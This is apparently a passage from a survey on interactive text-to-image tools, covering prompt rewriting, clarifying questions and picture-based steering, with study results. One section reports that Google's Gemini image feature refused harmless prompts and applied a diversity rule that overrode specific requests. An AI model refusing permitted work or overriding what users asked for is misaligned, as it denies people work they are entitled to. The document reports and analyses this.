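One prompt shows why a good reasoner helps so much. It describes a results board on which the Swifts draw 1–1 with the Otters and the Otters beat the Badgers 2–0. The captain of the bottom team must be celebrating, and three substitutes from the top team must be holding their heads in their hands. The prompt doesn't name the top or bottom team, but anyone can work out from the scores that the Otters have four points, the Swifts one and the Badgers none. A language model can then tell the generator to draw a cheering captain in Badger purple and three gloomy substitutes in Otter green. The prompts already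 have a median length of 169 words, so more description alone is unlikely to help much.

The benchmark's designers told the AI agent that drafted the tasks to avoid ones that a language model could solve by working out the answer and rewriting the prompt, but rewriting still more than doubled the strict score. Rewriting didn't help with perspective, where knowing the answer isn't enough to draw it. Small differences in a single row mean little, because some rows' scores changed by four points or more between two runs of GPT-Image-2.5 without rewriting.

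This result is compatible with the copying experiment by Jahani and colleagues, where hidden rewriting erased more than half of the gain from a better model. In GenOlympiad, a rewriter can work out the right answer from the prompt and general knowledge, but in the copying task the answer was in a target image that the rewriter didn't have access to.

The studies also used rewriters almost three years apart, so the newer one's greater ability may explain part of the contrast. A builder could check whether the kind of missing detail matters by giving one rewriter two sets of prompts, one missing details that anyone could infer and the other missing details that only the writers know. If it does matter, rewriting should clearly help with the first set and help much less, or not at all, with the second.

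A tool can use the same distinction to decide what to fill in:

| What settles the missing detail | Example | What the tool can do |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Which captain is celebrating | Work it out |
| General knowledge | A cherry tree has bare branches in winter | Fill it in, unless the prompt says otherwise |
| Something the user knows | The club's leaflets are green | Look in files the user has shared, or make the guess easy to change |
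| Taste | A boot or a hill | Offer pictures that differ |

Stored information helps mainly with the third row, since a user's usual taste may not suit the job.

### A rule that overrode the request

Google's Gemini app showed publicly what can happen when a tool fills gaps with a fixed rule. In February 2024, about three weeks after launching a new image feature, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the company's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and some pictures were inaccurate or offensive. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

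The rule addressed a real problem, the same one that appears when a system always shows a doctor as a man. The prompt "someone walking a dog" doesn't specify what the person looks like, so it is reasonable to vary who appears. "A white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, specifies much more, and for a historical scene, general knowledge settles much of what the people should look like. Google's rule was meant for open details, but it also affected details that were already fixed. Raghavan doesn't say how often this happened, or whether the tuning changed users' prompts or the model itself.

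A builder who adds such a rule should test it on a few hundred prompts where it should change nothing. Gemini's tuning would have looked successful if tested only on the prompts it was designed for.

### Should users see the rewritten prompt?

According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, the main language model automatically revises prompts "for improved performance", and developers can read the revised version. They decide whether their app's users see it too.

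The best reason to show the rewritten prompt is that people can then correct it. If the volunteer sees "a lone climber on a snowy peak", they can change it to a family on a hill before the tool draws anything. They can also tell whether the rewriter or the generator put the climber there.

On the other hand, rewriting may turn seven words into a long paragraph, and reading that paragraph takes much longer than judging a picture. Seeing a polished description might also make an undecided user settle for it too early. And some companies use rewriting as a safety filter, as Abdulrahman and colleagues mention, so showing every change could help people get around it.

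The rewritten prompt is also an incomplete record of what the system filled in, because the generator adds details that the prompt doesn't specify. If the rewriting happens inside the text encoder, there is no rewritten text to show. Abdulrahman and colleagues tried to match the encoder's spare positions to the words the rewriter would have added. For prompts that needed inference, they found the right prompt among 50 only 23.5% of the time. This is far better than the 2% expected by chance, but the matches are still much too unreliable to show to users.

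Showing users a short list of the tool's choices would avoid most of these problems. A vision model could compare the finished picture with the original request and list the main details the user didn't mention, such as "snowy peak, one climber, sunset", each with a button to change it. This works whether a detail came from the training data, the rewriter or a stored profile. To test whether the list is worth the screen space, a builder could show it to a random half of users and compare how many in each half end up with a picture they would use.

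## Deciding when to ask the user, and what to ask

If the tool lists the choices it made, a user can correct a bad guess after seeing the picture. Asking a clarifying question first can prevent the bad guess, but it takes up the time of users whose wishes the tool would have guessed correctly. Whether to ask depends on how likely the answer is to change the picture and how much that change would matter to the user.

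### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists measure this as the value of information. Pranav M R and colleagues write it like this for a clarifying question:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is a picture the tool could make, and U(y) is a score for how well that picture would serve the user. The last term is the expected score of the best picture the tool could make now. The term before it is the expected score of the best picture it could make after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. V is the difference, and the question is worth asking if V is larger than the effort of answering.

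Suppose 70% of hiking clubs want a gentle hill on their icon and 30% want a jagged peak. The right landscape is worth 10 points to a club and the wrong one is worth 0. A tool that draws the hill without asking scores 7 on average, and a tool that asks scores 10, so asking gains 3 points. If the nuisance of answering is equivalent to losing 4 points, the tool should draw the hill without asking.

V is never negative, because the tool can always ignore the answer. But it is often zero, either because the user doesn't care or because no answer would change what the tool draws. Suppose the tool asks how many members the club has, and the chance that the club wants a hill is 60% if it is small and 80% if it is large. The answer changes the probability, but the tool draws the hill either way.

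Some questions are useful only because of the questions they lead to. Asking whether the club already has a leaflet doesn't settle any detail of the icon, but if the volunteer says yes, the tool can ask for a copy, which may settle the colours, lettering and style together. A tool that judges each question only by what its own answer settles will never ask about the leaflet.

### One question or none

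*When to Ask a Question* uses a small mathematical model to work out how many questions a tool should ask. A user has n yes-or-no preferences. The tool asks about k of them, guesses the rest, and gets B guesses wrong. The user's score is:

U = n − k − B

The user loses one point for answering a question, the same as for a wrong guess. So it is never worth asking about a feature only to get that feature right, because the user loses a point for certain instead of possibly losing one. A question is worth asking only if the answer also helps the tool guess the other features.

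In the model it does, because there are two types of user with opposite preferences on every feature. Each of a user's preferences then flips with probability p, which the paper calls noise. For example, family clubs might like gentle hills, bright colours and round lettering, and mountaineering clubs the reverse. With ten features and 10% noise, a typical family club differs from its type on one feature.

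If the two types are equally common, the scores are as follows:

| Questions | Features left to guess | Chance that a guess is wrong | Expected wrong guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 18% | 1.62 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 8 | 18% | 1.44 | 6.56 |

After one answer, the tool has a 90% chance of inferring the club's type correctly. Its guess about another feature then has an 82% chance of being right. The guess is right if the inferred type is correct and the feature fits the club's actual type (0.9 × 0.9), or if the inferred type is wrong and the feature doesn't fit the actual type (0.1 × 0.1).

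Surprisingly, another answer doesn't lower the 18% error rate. If it agrees with the earlier one, the tool's confidence rises but its guess stays the same. If it disagrees, the guess again has only a 50% chance of being right. The user therefore gives up a full point to save 0.18 of a wrong guess.

With more noise, even one question is not worth asking. As p approaches 50%, it becomes hard to infer the user's type from an answer, or to predict the other features from the type.

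### Who pays for a good average

Now suppose that 90% of clubs are family clubs. A tool that asks nothing gives every club the family icon. The average score is 8.2, the best available, but family clubs get 9 and mountaineering clubs get 1.

One question can't raise that average. A club that gives a mountaineering answer is equally likely to be a family club with an odd preference (0.9 × 0.1) or a mountaineering club with a typical one (0.1 × 0.9). If the tool follows the answer anyway, both types score 7.38. Out of ten clubs, nine lose 1.62 points each and one gains 6.38, so the average falls.

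Whether that is an improvement depends on how much inequality matters. *When to Ask a Question* scores outcomes with a standard welfare formula, the average of U^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where a higher γ gives more weight to users who do badly. The formula is the plain average at γ = 0 and ranks outcomes by their geometric mean as γ approaches 1. The geometric mean of the two types' average scores is 7.22 without a question (9^0.9 × 1^0.1) and 7.38 with one, so asking is slightly better by this measure.

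The paper itself applies the formula to each user's actual result, including good or bad luck, which has some odd consequences. When γ is high, the tool should hedge by mixing features from both types. As γ increases, the best number of questions can rise at first but eventually falls. If only the worst-off user counts, the tool should ask nothing. However many questions it asks, an unlucky user can still score zero if every remaining guess is wrong. In the example with equal types, a hedging tool that asks nothing leaves about 6 users in a million with zero. Asking one question doubles that number, since fewer guesses have to go wrong.

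This reversal depends on deducting as many points for a question as for a mistake. *When to Ask a Question* also tested a deduction of 0.3 points per question, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked. The best number of questions was four for the plain average, nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10. With this smaller deduction, someone who answers all ten questions is sure of 7 points, so asking protects the worst-off users.

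The model assumes that the tool has accurate figures for how common each preference is, that answering is equally burdensome for everyone, and that everyone has an answer. It also rules out asking users directly which type they are, since types may have no name and people may not want to say.

A picture can substitute for the missing name. Suppose the tool shows the family icon with a small mountaineering version beside it, and switching loses the user one point. Family clubs keep their 9 points and mountaineering clubs get 8, so the average is 8.9, better than either asking everyone or asking no one. This ignores the effort of glancing at the alternative, but that is much less than the effort of answering a question. When most users want the same thing, letting them correct a default is likely to work better than making everyone answer a question.

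### Belief graphs

A real tool has to estimate how common each preference is. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 to make these estimates and record them in a "belief graph".

The graph lists the things that might appear in the picture. For "homemade breakfast on a wooden table", it includes the breakfast and the table, unmentioned things such as a fork (with a 35% probability), and background details such as the style and the time of day. Each has a probability of appearing and an importance score from 0 to 1. Each also has attributes, such as the type of cuisine, with their own importance scores and a probability for every likely value. Links record relations between the things, such as the breakfast being on the table. Users can see and edit the graph, so they can correct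 the system's beliefs without waiting to be asked.

One version of the system picks the question with the highest score:

score = importance of the thing × importance of the attribute × probability that the thing appears × entropy

Entropy is the uncertainty about the value, in bits. Hahn and colleagues give an example in which a dog chases a rabbit. The table compares three possible questions. It leaves out the rabbit's own importance and probability, which affect both of the rabbit's rows equally.

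| Question | Importance | Entropy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the rabbit? | 0.9 | about 2.3 | 2.1 |
| What is the rabbit's expression? | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| What is the dog doing to the rabbit? | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The rabbit is 80% likely to look scared, so asking about its expression would reveal little. The chase matters as much as the colour, but the prompt already specifies the chase.

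This score approximates the value of information. Entropy measures how unsure the tool is, so the importance scores have to account for how much an answer would improve the picture. These scores are a language model's rough estimates of what people in general care about. The system ranks the cuisine above the wood of the table, but Pranav M R and colleagues point out that the reverse would be true in a picture for a furniture catalogue.

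Hahn and colleagues compared the formula with two simpler approaches. In one, the language model read the belief graph and the conversation and wrote its own question. In the other, it saw only the conversation and instructions to avoid repetition, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant and make the question easy to answer. A simulated user with a full description of the target picture answered 15 questions. The table shows how well the final pictures matched that description, measured by VQAScore, on three image collections.

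| | COCO | ImageInWords | DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.298 | 0.371 | 0.353 |
| Formula | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.685 |
| Language model with graph | 0.663 | 0.570 | 0.855 |
| Language model with principles | 0.775 | 0.662 | 0.955 |

Hahn and colleagues report at least doubling the VQAScore within five turns. The best version's final score is at least twice the starting score on COCO and DesignBench, but on ImageInWords the best score is only 1.8 times the starting one.

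The formula came last of the three. It sometimes asked about things the prompt had already mentioned, such as whether the picture should contain a cake. The language model that used the graph relied too heavily on importance scores that could be wrong. The version that did best asked broader questions, such as "What else is present in the image?" Broad questions suit a simulated user with a full description to read from, but Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that real users would find them harder to answer.

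The human evidence is weaker than it first appears. Raters saw four pictures for each target, three from the question-asking systems and one from the plain generator, and picked one of the three in about 80% of cases, when random picks would have produced 75%. They judged the plain generator's picture closest to the target in content in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 25% by chance. In a separate survey of 143 regular users of image tools, 91% thought clarifying questions could help or were likely to help, but they judged the feature from a description and hadn't tried it.

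### Answering with pictures

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks users questions and has them answer by choosing a picture. In the paper's example, a user types "an app icon for hiking". The system asks what the main element should be and shows icons with mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. The user clicks on the mountain and gets the next question.

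The system stores Sarah's intent as a list of features and values, which grows with each answer:

R₁ = R₀ ∪ {(main element, mountain)}

R₀ contains whatever the prompt stated. A language model proposes features that the list leaves open, such as the colours or the drawing style. It then imagines several complete icons that fit the list so far, and the system estimates probabilities from those. If 12 of 20 imagined icons are green, green gets 60%. Each possible question then gets a score called the expected alignment utility gain:

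EAUG = α_v × H(v)

H(v) is the entropy of feature v, and α_v estimates how strongly that feature affects the overall result. The system asks the question with the highest score. The score is close to Hahn and colleagues' formula, but its probabilities come from imagined pictures instead of numbers that the language model assigns directly.

The system makes the options by generating one picture for each value of the feature, with the same seed and settings, and changing only the part of the prompt about that feature. This is meant to let Sarah compare a mountain with a boot without one being a watercolour and the other a photograph. Users can also choose "Other" and type something else, or edit the list of features directly. When Sarah submits the list, a language model writes guidelines for prompting the particular generator, then follows them to write a prompt that covers everything on the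 list.

Choosing questions based on a model's uncertainty misses the cases where the model is confidently wrong. If all 20 imagined icons show a landscape without people, the entropy for people is zero and the system will never ask about them. The volunteer, who needs a family on the hill, would have to mention them unprompted. A builder could reduce the problem by occasionally asking about something that looks settled, or by adding one unlikely option to each set.

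Wen and colleagues tested the system on simulated users with 29 professional design tasks. Similarity to the target pictures, measured by DreamSim, was 0.554 for the original prompts and 0.557 after automatic rewriting. It rose to 0.611 when a language model asked whatever questions it thought useful, and to 0.621 when the formula chose the questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking questions at all. The formula's extra 0.010 is small next to the 95% intervals of about ±0.09, although the formula reached a given similarity with fewer questions.

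They also ran a study in which 128 people each had up to 15 minutes to design something of their own, such as a logo, a poster or an app icon. Half used the system and half wrote prompts by hand. People who used the system rated alignment 19.8% higher, at 21.84 compared with 18.23.

Each of those totals is the sum of four ratings on seven-point scales, so the average difference is 0.9 points per rating. Three of the ratings correspond to the capability, instruction and intentionality gaps described by Subramonyam and colleagues, and the fourth is an overall assessment. The ratings cover how well the system helped people get what they envisioned, which is broader than whether the picture matched it. But people were pursuing their own goals, so the result is more relevant to the volunteer than any copying test.

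Users of the system needed an average of 4.88 finished pictures to reach a result they were happy with, compared with 8.06 for the other group. But the 64 people using the system also answered 676 questions, or about 10.6 each. At four options a question, each person would have looked at about 42 extra pictures. They didn't rate their workload significantly differently from the other group, perhaps because glancing at a small picture takes less effort than rewriting a prompt. They rated 53% of the questions useful, and a few wanted to be able to skip questions or go back.

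The comparison group had only a text box and couldn't edit a picture by conversation, which users of current tools can do. No group answered questions that a language model had chosen without the formula, so the study can't show whether the formula helped real people either.

One participant said, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." But Wen and colleagues note that their method assumes the preferences exist beforehand, so it is better suited to people who have a goal but can't describe it than to people who haven't formed one. Someone still forming a goal may click on a picture of a mountain because it's the nicest of four, and the system will then treat the mountain as a settled preference.

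### Training a model to ask

Both of these systems tell an existing language model how to ask questions. Pranav M R and colleagues instead trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the information its questions uncovered.

They used the same kind of request as in their test of guessing, with some details of a photograph left out. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole, with two birds on a nearby light. Among its eight hidden details are that the sign shows a black horse and buggy, that the sky is blue and that the birds are sitting apart. The assistant questions a simulated user, which has the full description but has instructions to answer only what the assistant asks. At the end the assistant writes its own description of the picture, and another model checks which hidden details are in it:

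reward = hidden details recovered / hidden details in total

Rewarding the final result of a conversation is a practical way to train for value of information. The value of each question is the expected result after it minus the expected result before it. When these values are added up over the conversation, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final result minus the result expected at the start. The reward therefore reflects the total value of the questions, and nobody has to score them one by one.

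During training, the assistant held 32 conversations about the same request, and each conversation's score was the share of details it recovered minus the average share across all 32. If the average was four of the eight details, a conversation that recovered six scored 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25, and training made its questions more likely. A detail that anyone could guess from the request, such as the blue sky, tends to turn up in most of the conversations and raise the average, so guessing it adds little to the score.

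With one question allowed per hidden detail, the original model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. Without any questions, the original recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so training improved the model's questions but not its guesses. The original model's questions were poor. The test requests had between eight and nine hidden details on average, and asking that many questions helped it recover only about one more detail than guessing did.

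### Stopping too soon

When the assistant could decide when to stop asking questions, it stopped too early. Its limit was now twice the number of hidden details, but it asked fewer questions than before, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points depending on the version and the type of simulated user. This was probably because a fixed limit or the user had always ended the questioning during training, so the reward never depended on the assistant's decision to ask again or stop.

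Training that decision as well wouldn't be enough, because the reward doesn't penalize questions. An assistant trained only to recover details would learn to keep asking until it hit the limit. The reward would have to include a penalty for each question the user answers, and the builder would have to find out how much of a burden answering is for real users.

Pranav M R and colleagues also trained the assistant with simulated users who could lose patience at any moment, expecting it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. But with impatient test users, that version recovered 65.9% of the details, less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users.

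### What simulated users can't teach

Training made the assistant's questions longer and broader. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more like "What specific details should be included for the buildings?" In tests with simulated users and a fixed number of questions, its questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the original model's.

Pranav M R and colleagues checked whether the assistant was exploiting the simulator by getting several details out of one question. Only 1% of the details that simulated users gave were unrelated to the question. But 31% of their answers contained two or more hidden details, and the assistant had asked for 81% of the details only by topic, for example by asking about the background without mentioning its colour. Asking by topic is legitimate, since people answer such questions too, but a question about the background works only if the user has one in mind.

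Simulated users usually know what they want from the start. *VisInteract* (2026), a system for making charts, uses one with a list of requirements and a finished reference chart. It is instructed to say it has no strong preference when asked about anything outside the list. Such a user can't be unsure, change its mind or discover a new preference partway through, though DiscoverLLM's simulated users are an exception. Training on users like these teaches an assistant to extract a goal, but not to help someone form one. Asking the hiking-club volunteer "What should be included in the background?" doesn't help them decide.

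### People answering the trained model

Pranav M R and colleagues tested whether the training worked with real users by having 76 people recreate photographs in 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt, and answered up to 15 questions one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. The tool then made a single picture. Each participant did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the original, in an order they did not choose. The table shows averages per round.

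| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain is how much closer the final picture was to the intended one than a picture made from the participant's first prompt was. It was almost twice as large with the trained assistant. Participants also spent less time and gave fewer answers, though they read and wrote more words.

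Fewer answers could mean that people felt they had said enough, as Pranav M R and colleagues suspect, or that the longer questions tired them. The first explanation fits the results better, because the pictures were closer to the photographs. This advantage also held between rounds with the same number of answers, from three to five. There was no significant difference when people answered at most one question, which again suggests that the benefit came from the questions.

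It is less clear how much the improvement matters. The similarity scores come from a neural network, and a difference of 0.0075 between the two assistants might not be visible. Nobody asked participants which pictures they preferred. The assistants also had less missing detail to recover than in the simulated tests, because participants could earn a bonus and wrote first prompts with a median of 74 words, compared with the volunteer's seven.

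The study doesn't resolve two weaknesses of the simulated tests. Participants decided when to stop, so it didn't test the assistant's tendency to stop too soon. Like other copying tests, it also gave every participant a fixed goal, with the answers on the screen. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to people whose preferences are uncertain or still changing.

### Choosing the type of question

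The picture options in Adaptive Prompt Elicitation and the trained assistant's broad questions suit different users. Someone who already knows what they want can give three details in answer to one open question, but would have to click through three sets of pictures to give the same details. Pictures are much easier for someone who hasn't decided, or who knows the right icon only on sight.

A tool doesn't have to choose between them in advance. Pranav M R and colleagues describe A-MPQC, a 2026 system for visual design that switches between open questions, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions as users answer or reject them. The same idea would work for the icon. The tool could open with "What should people feel when they see it?" If the volunteer replies "I'm not sure", that is a reason to show four different icons next rather than ask another open question.

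### Testing whether a question earns its place

A builder can measure the value of a particular question without a formula:

1. Write down every likely answer and generate 20 pictures for each. If the pictures look the same whatever the answer, the generator can't use the information, and asking for it only raises false hopes.
2. Show a few dozen users the pictures for different answers, in random order and without the question. If nearly everyone picks the same kind, make that the default and let the others change it.
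3. For the questions that are left, ask a random half of users and give the other half a picture straight away. Compare the share of each half who end up with a picture they would use, and the time they take.
4. Break the results down by what users wanted. A question that does nothing for the average may still rescue the mountaineering clubs.

The comparison in step 3 has to include people who leave when they see the question. Suppose half of users end up satisfied without the question, and 5% of the people who see it leave. Satisfaction among those who stay must then rise above 52.6% for the question to help overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%, the builder would need about 390 users in each of the two groups.

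Showing the user a draft is also a way of asking what they want. Current tools can produce one in seconds, and the user can object to anything in it, including details the tool would not have asked about. A question is therefore worth asking only if it works better than a draft, but neither human study compared the two using a tool that lets people edit the result.

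## Letting users steer with pictures, sketches and examples

The volunteer can see from a draft what is wrong with the icon, but with a text box they still have to put the problem into words. Tools can also let people pick the best of several versions, upload a reference picture, sketch a layout, draw an arrow on the image, brush over the part they want to change (a mask) or move a slider. For music, people can hum a tune or upload a sample.

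### Why choosing can be easier than describing

Users can choose between two pictures just by comparing them, whereas describing a look requires them to notice which features matter, find words for those features and predict how the model will respond to the words.

The words users have are often too broad. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* that a request for a "modern" interface could mean flat shapes, frosted-glass effects or several other styles. Someone who wants frosted glass may not know that designers call it glassmorphism, but would spot it in a row of examples.

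Textures are even harder to describe. In the *OnomaCompass* study, 11 Japanese students designed surfaces for a vase and a pair of headphones, once by chatting with Nano Banana and once by browsing two linked maps. One map held 676 pictures of textures, and the other held 235 invented words whose sounds suggest textures. Clicking a word highlighted the pictures made from it. One participant remarked how hard it is to name a texture between "fluffy" and "jagged". Users could reach such a texture without naming it by generating a video that turned one texture into the other and taking a frame from the middle.

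Participants' frustration averaged 23 out of 100 with the maps and 57 with the chat tool, and they felt stuck less often with the maps. But they rated the chat tool more usable (76 against 68 out of 100), and many found the maps awkward to navigate. The study didn't measure whether people got the textures they wanted. The maps also came with hundreds of examples while the chat started blank, so an ordinary gallery might have helped as much as the invented words.

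A choice gives the tool very little information. Picking one picture out of nine provides at most 3.2 bits. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* nevertheless starts from the premise that asking people which of two outputs they prefer is usually an easier and more reliable way to get feedback. Experiments can test whether a few reliable bits are more useful than a paragraph of unreliable information.

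### Picking a variation

In the copying test by Vafa and colleagues, people who rewrote their prompts improved only modestly. The researchers then recruited 500 other people and compared rewriting prompts with picking pictures. Those who picked typed one prompt, which they couldn't change, and saw one picture. In each of four further rounds, they saw two variations and either chose one or kept the picture they had.

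The tool made the variations by disturbing the model's internal starting point. Let z be the random noise behind the current picture and ε some fresh noise. The noise for a variation is:

z′ = ((1 − s)z + sε) / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The number s sets the step size. At s = 0.1, the mixture is 0.99 times the old noise plus 0.11 times the new, so the picture should stay much the same. At s = 0.5, the old and new noise have equal weight. At s = 1, only the new noise remains, as if the user had rerun the prompt with a new seed. The division keeps the noise at the strength the model was trained to handle.

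Large steps help when the user is far from the goal image, and small ones help when the user is close. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find good step sizes, with a simulated user that always chose the picture closest to the goal image, as measured by DreamSim. The reward for each session was how much closer the last picture was to the goal than the first.

For each round, the system kept the average reward for ten step sizes between 0.1 and 1. Before a session, it drew a random value for each size from a bell curve centred on that average, and used the size with the highest value. Sizes with few trials had wider curves, so they sometimes drew the highest value and were tried again. This method, called Thompson sampling, gradually concentrates on the sizes that work. After 60,000 simulated sessions, the researchers tested the learned sizes with people. The system never used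 the goal image to choose its suggestions.

The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal image than the first one was, again measured by DreamSim. The tiles were abstract geometric patterns, included because they are hard to describe.

| | General pictures | Abstract tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Picking from random variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
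| Picking, with learned step sizes | 74.2% | 70.7% |

The average gain in similarity with learned steps was 2.1 times the gain from rewriting on general pictures and 2.5 times on tiles.

On general pictures, learned picking beat rewriting by 19.5 points, about three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit of the learning itself is less certain. It added 12.2 points on general pictures, with a standard error of about 7, and only 3.9 points on tiles.

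Picking also had two built-in advantages. People who picked could keep a good picture, but for those who rewrote their prompts, each new picture replaced the last, so someone might make a good copy on the third try and a worse one on the fifth. People who picked also saw nine pictures in all, compared with five for those who rewrote. A fairer test would let both groups keep their favourite and show them the same number of pictures.

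The model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was already old and small at the time. Current models follow text much better, which should help people who rewrite their prompts, but offering more than two suggestions per round would probably help people who pick from suggestions. The size of the gap today is therefore unknown. The method also needs access to the model's noise, which the researchers couldn't get through commercial services.

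### Picking without access to the model

A builder who can't change the noise can vary the prompt instead. Li, Liao and Holz (2026), in *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, describe a system called APPO that shows nine pictures per round, each from a different prompt. Users click the ones they like and never see the prompts. If someone likes three of the nine, the next round consists of:

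- the three prompts they liked, unchanged;
- three prompts that move the rejected ones towards the liked ones, after a language model has compared the two groups and written down what the user seems to prefer, such as golden light and weathered wood;
- three new prompts that combine elements of the liked ones and then alter the result.

A last check restores anything from the user's original prompt that has dropped out.

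The third group keeps the system from settling too early. When the revised prompts closely resemble the liked ones, APPO is meant to make bigger changes so that the user doesn't get nine near-copies. But the formula printed in the paper gives the smallest changes when the prompts are most alike, so a builder should follow the description rather than the formula.

Li and colleagues compared APPO with three other tools in a study of 16 people aged 24 to 28. PromptCharm helps users edit prompts, DSPy revises prompts in response to written comments, and the third tool asked clarifying questions using the method by Hahn and colleagues. With each tool, participants made one copy of a target image and one picture of their own choosing, with up to ten rounds per picture.

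With APPO, participants were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average, compared with more than six for PromptCharm. DSPy took about as many rounds as APPO but more time, because people had to write comments. The question-asking tool also took longer. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with APPO than with any of the other tools.

The saving is smaller than the number of rounds suggests. Four rounds of nine pictures means looking at up to 36 pictures, and the times exclude the roughly 20 seconds it took to generate each set. Only the participants judged when a picture was satisfactory, so some may have accepted worse pictures when they could only click.

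Participants did miss using words. They said they could express themselves less well with APPO than with PromptCharm or DSPy on both tasks, and less well than with the question-asking tool when making a picture of their own.

### What nobody shows, nobody can choose

APPO failed in two of its 32 trials. In one, a participant wanted Jörmungandr, the giant serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember the name and asked for a big creature with a long, coiled body, sharp teeth and scary eyes. The system drew several fantasy creatures over ten rounds, but never Jörmungandr. Li and colleagues explain that the participant broke the study's rule of naming the main objects in the first prompt. But people who can't name what they want are the ones who most need an alternative to words. A web search or a picture from a book would have quickly identified the creature.

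The rule follows from the system's instructions, which tell the language model to keep the subject and vary the style. If the volunteer starts with "a climber on a mountain", they may get the climber in watercolour, in neon and as a woodcut, but clicking will probably never turn the climber into a family. The noise-based method has much the same limit, because the prompt stays fixed. A builder who wants picking to help undecided users should make the first set of images differ in subject as well as style.

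Even a wide first set of pictures can miss the kind the user wants. Suppose 2% of the pictures a tool makes from a prompt are of that kind. The chance that at least one appears is 17% among nine independent pictures and 52% among 36. It takes 114 pictures to reach 90%. Typing a few words would be much quicker than looking through that many, so a tool that lets users choose from pictures should also keep a text box.

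### Liking parts of several pictures

The other trial failed for a different reason. The participant clicked on several pictures because each had one feature they wanted, hoping to combine them later. The pictures also had features they didn't want, and APPO couldn't distinguish these from the wanted ones.

*Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this situation. The system uses relevance feedback, an old idea from search engines in which users mark results as relevant or not and the engine adjusts the search. A vision model labels every picture using a fixed list of features, which the researchers drew up with five senior photographers. The system then works out the user's preference for each feature separately.

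Suppose a round has ten icons, half of them watercolours. The user likes four of the five watercolours and one of the five others. The system compares these counts using an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (liked watercolours × disliked others) / (disliked watercolours × liked others)

Every count starts at 1 to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio is (5 × 5) / (2 × 2) = 6.25. A ratio above 1 suggests the user likes watercolour. In the next round, the system picks each style with a probability proportional to its ratio. If the ratios of all the other styles add up to 1, it picks watercolour 86% of the time (6.25 / 7.25).

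A round counts for more when about half of its pictures have the feature. If all ten icons are watercolours, the user's clicks don't show whether they prefer watercolour, so the round gets a weight of zero.

Features such as brightness need a different calculation. If a user likes medium brightness and rejects both very dark and very bright pictures, the two groups may have the same average brightness, so the system measures how far each picture is from the average of the liked ones. It narrows its choices only when the liked pictures are clearly closer to that average than the rejected ones.

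The system also deals with broad features first. It settles the overall style, then composition and colour, and then details such as texture.

Fifteen volunteers each copied ten target images, with a limit of 15 rounds. They needed 11.20 rounds on average with this system and 13.93 with APPO, and their final pictures were closer to the targets. When the researchers removed the broad-to-fine ordering, the average rose to 14.63 rounds. In sessions without a target, volunteers again finished sooner and reported a lower workload with this system than with APPO.

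APPO needed fewer than four rounds in its own study and almost 14 in this one. The models, targets and participants all differed, so a round count from one study can't serve as a benchmark in another.

The volunteers in this study had also received training. They had to judge each picture as a whole and keep their preferences steady, which someone with an unformed goal can't do. The system also can't learn a preference for anything outside its fixed list, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and a photographer's list probably doesn't include "safe for small children".

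Other systems learn from many people's choices instead. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* describes an agent trained on people's preferences over successive rounds. The agent identifies types of user and offers each a varied set of expanded prompts. The visual questions of Wen and colleagues combine picking and asking, because the system names the feature and the user answers with a picture.

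### Drawing on the picture

A user who wants to move the dog to the left can show this by drawing an arrow. Picking from generated versions is slower, because the user has to wait for one in which the dog happens to have moved and nothing else has got worse.

*Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (Park, George and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking for such changes, with 17 professional designers and 13 design students. In the first, participants brushed a mask over part of the picture with a mouse and typed an instruction. In the second, they used a pen to draw arrows, circles or rough shapes on the picture, or to write short notes on it. The third allowed both. Everyone made seven kinds of edit with each method, trying to match a target image.

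Drawing was faster than typing for edits that involved position, size, direction or copying a feature from one object to another. Turning an object took 16.9 seconds with the pen and 30.3 seconds with text. The two methods did not differ significantly in speed for adding an object, changing its shape or adding a pattern. Timing started at the first keystroke or pen stroke, so it excluded any time people spent beforehand working out what to type or draw.

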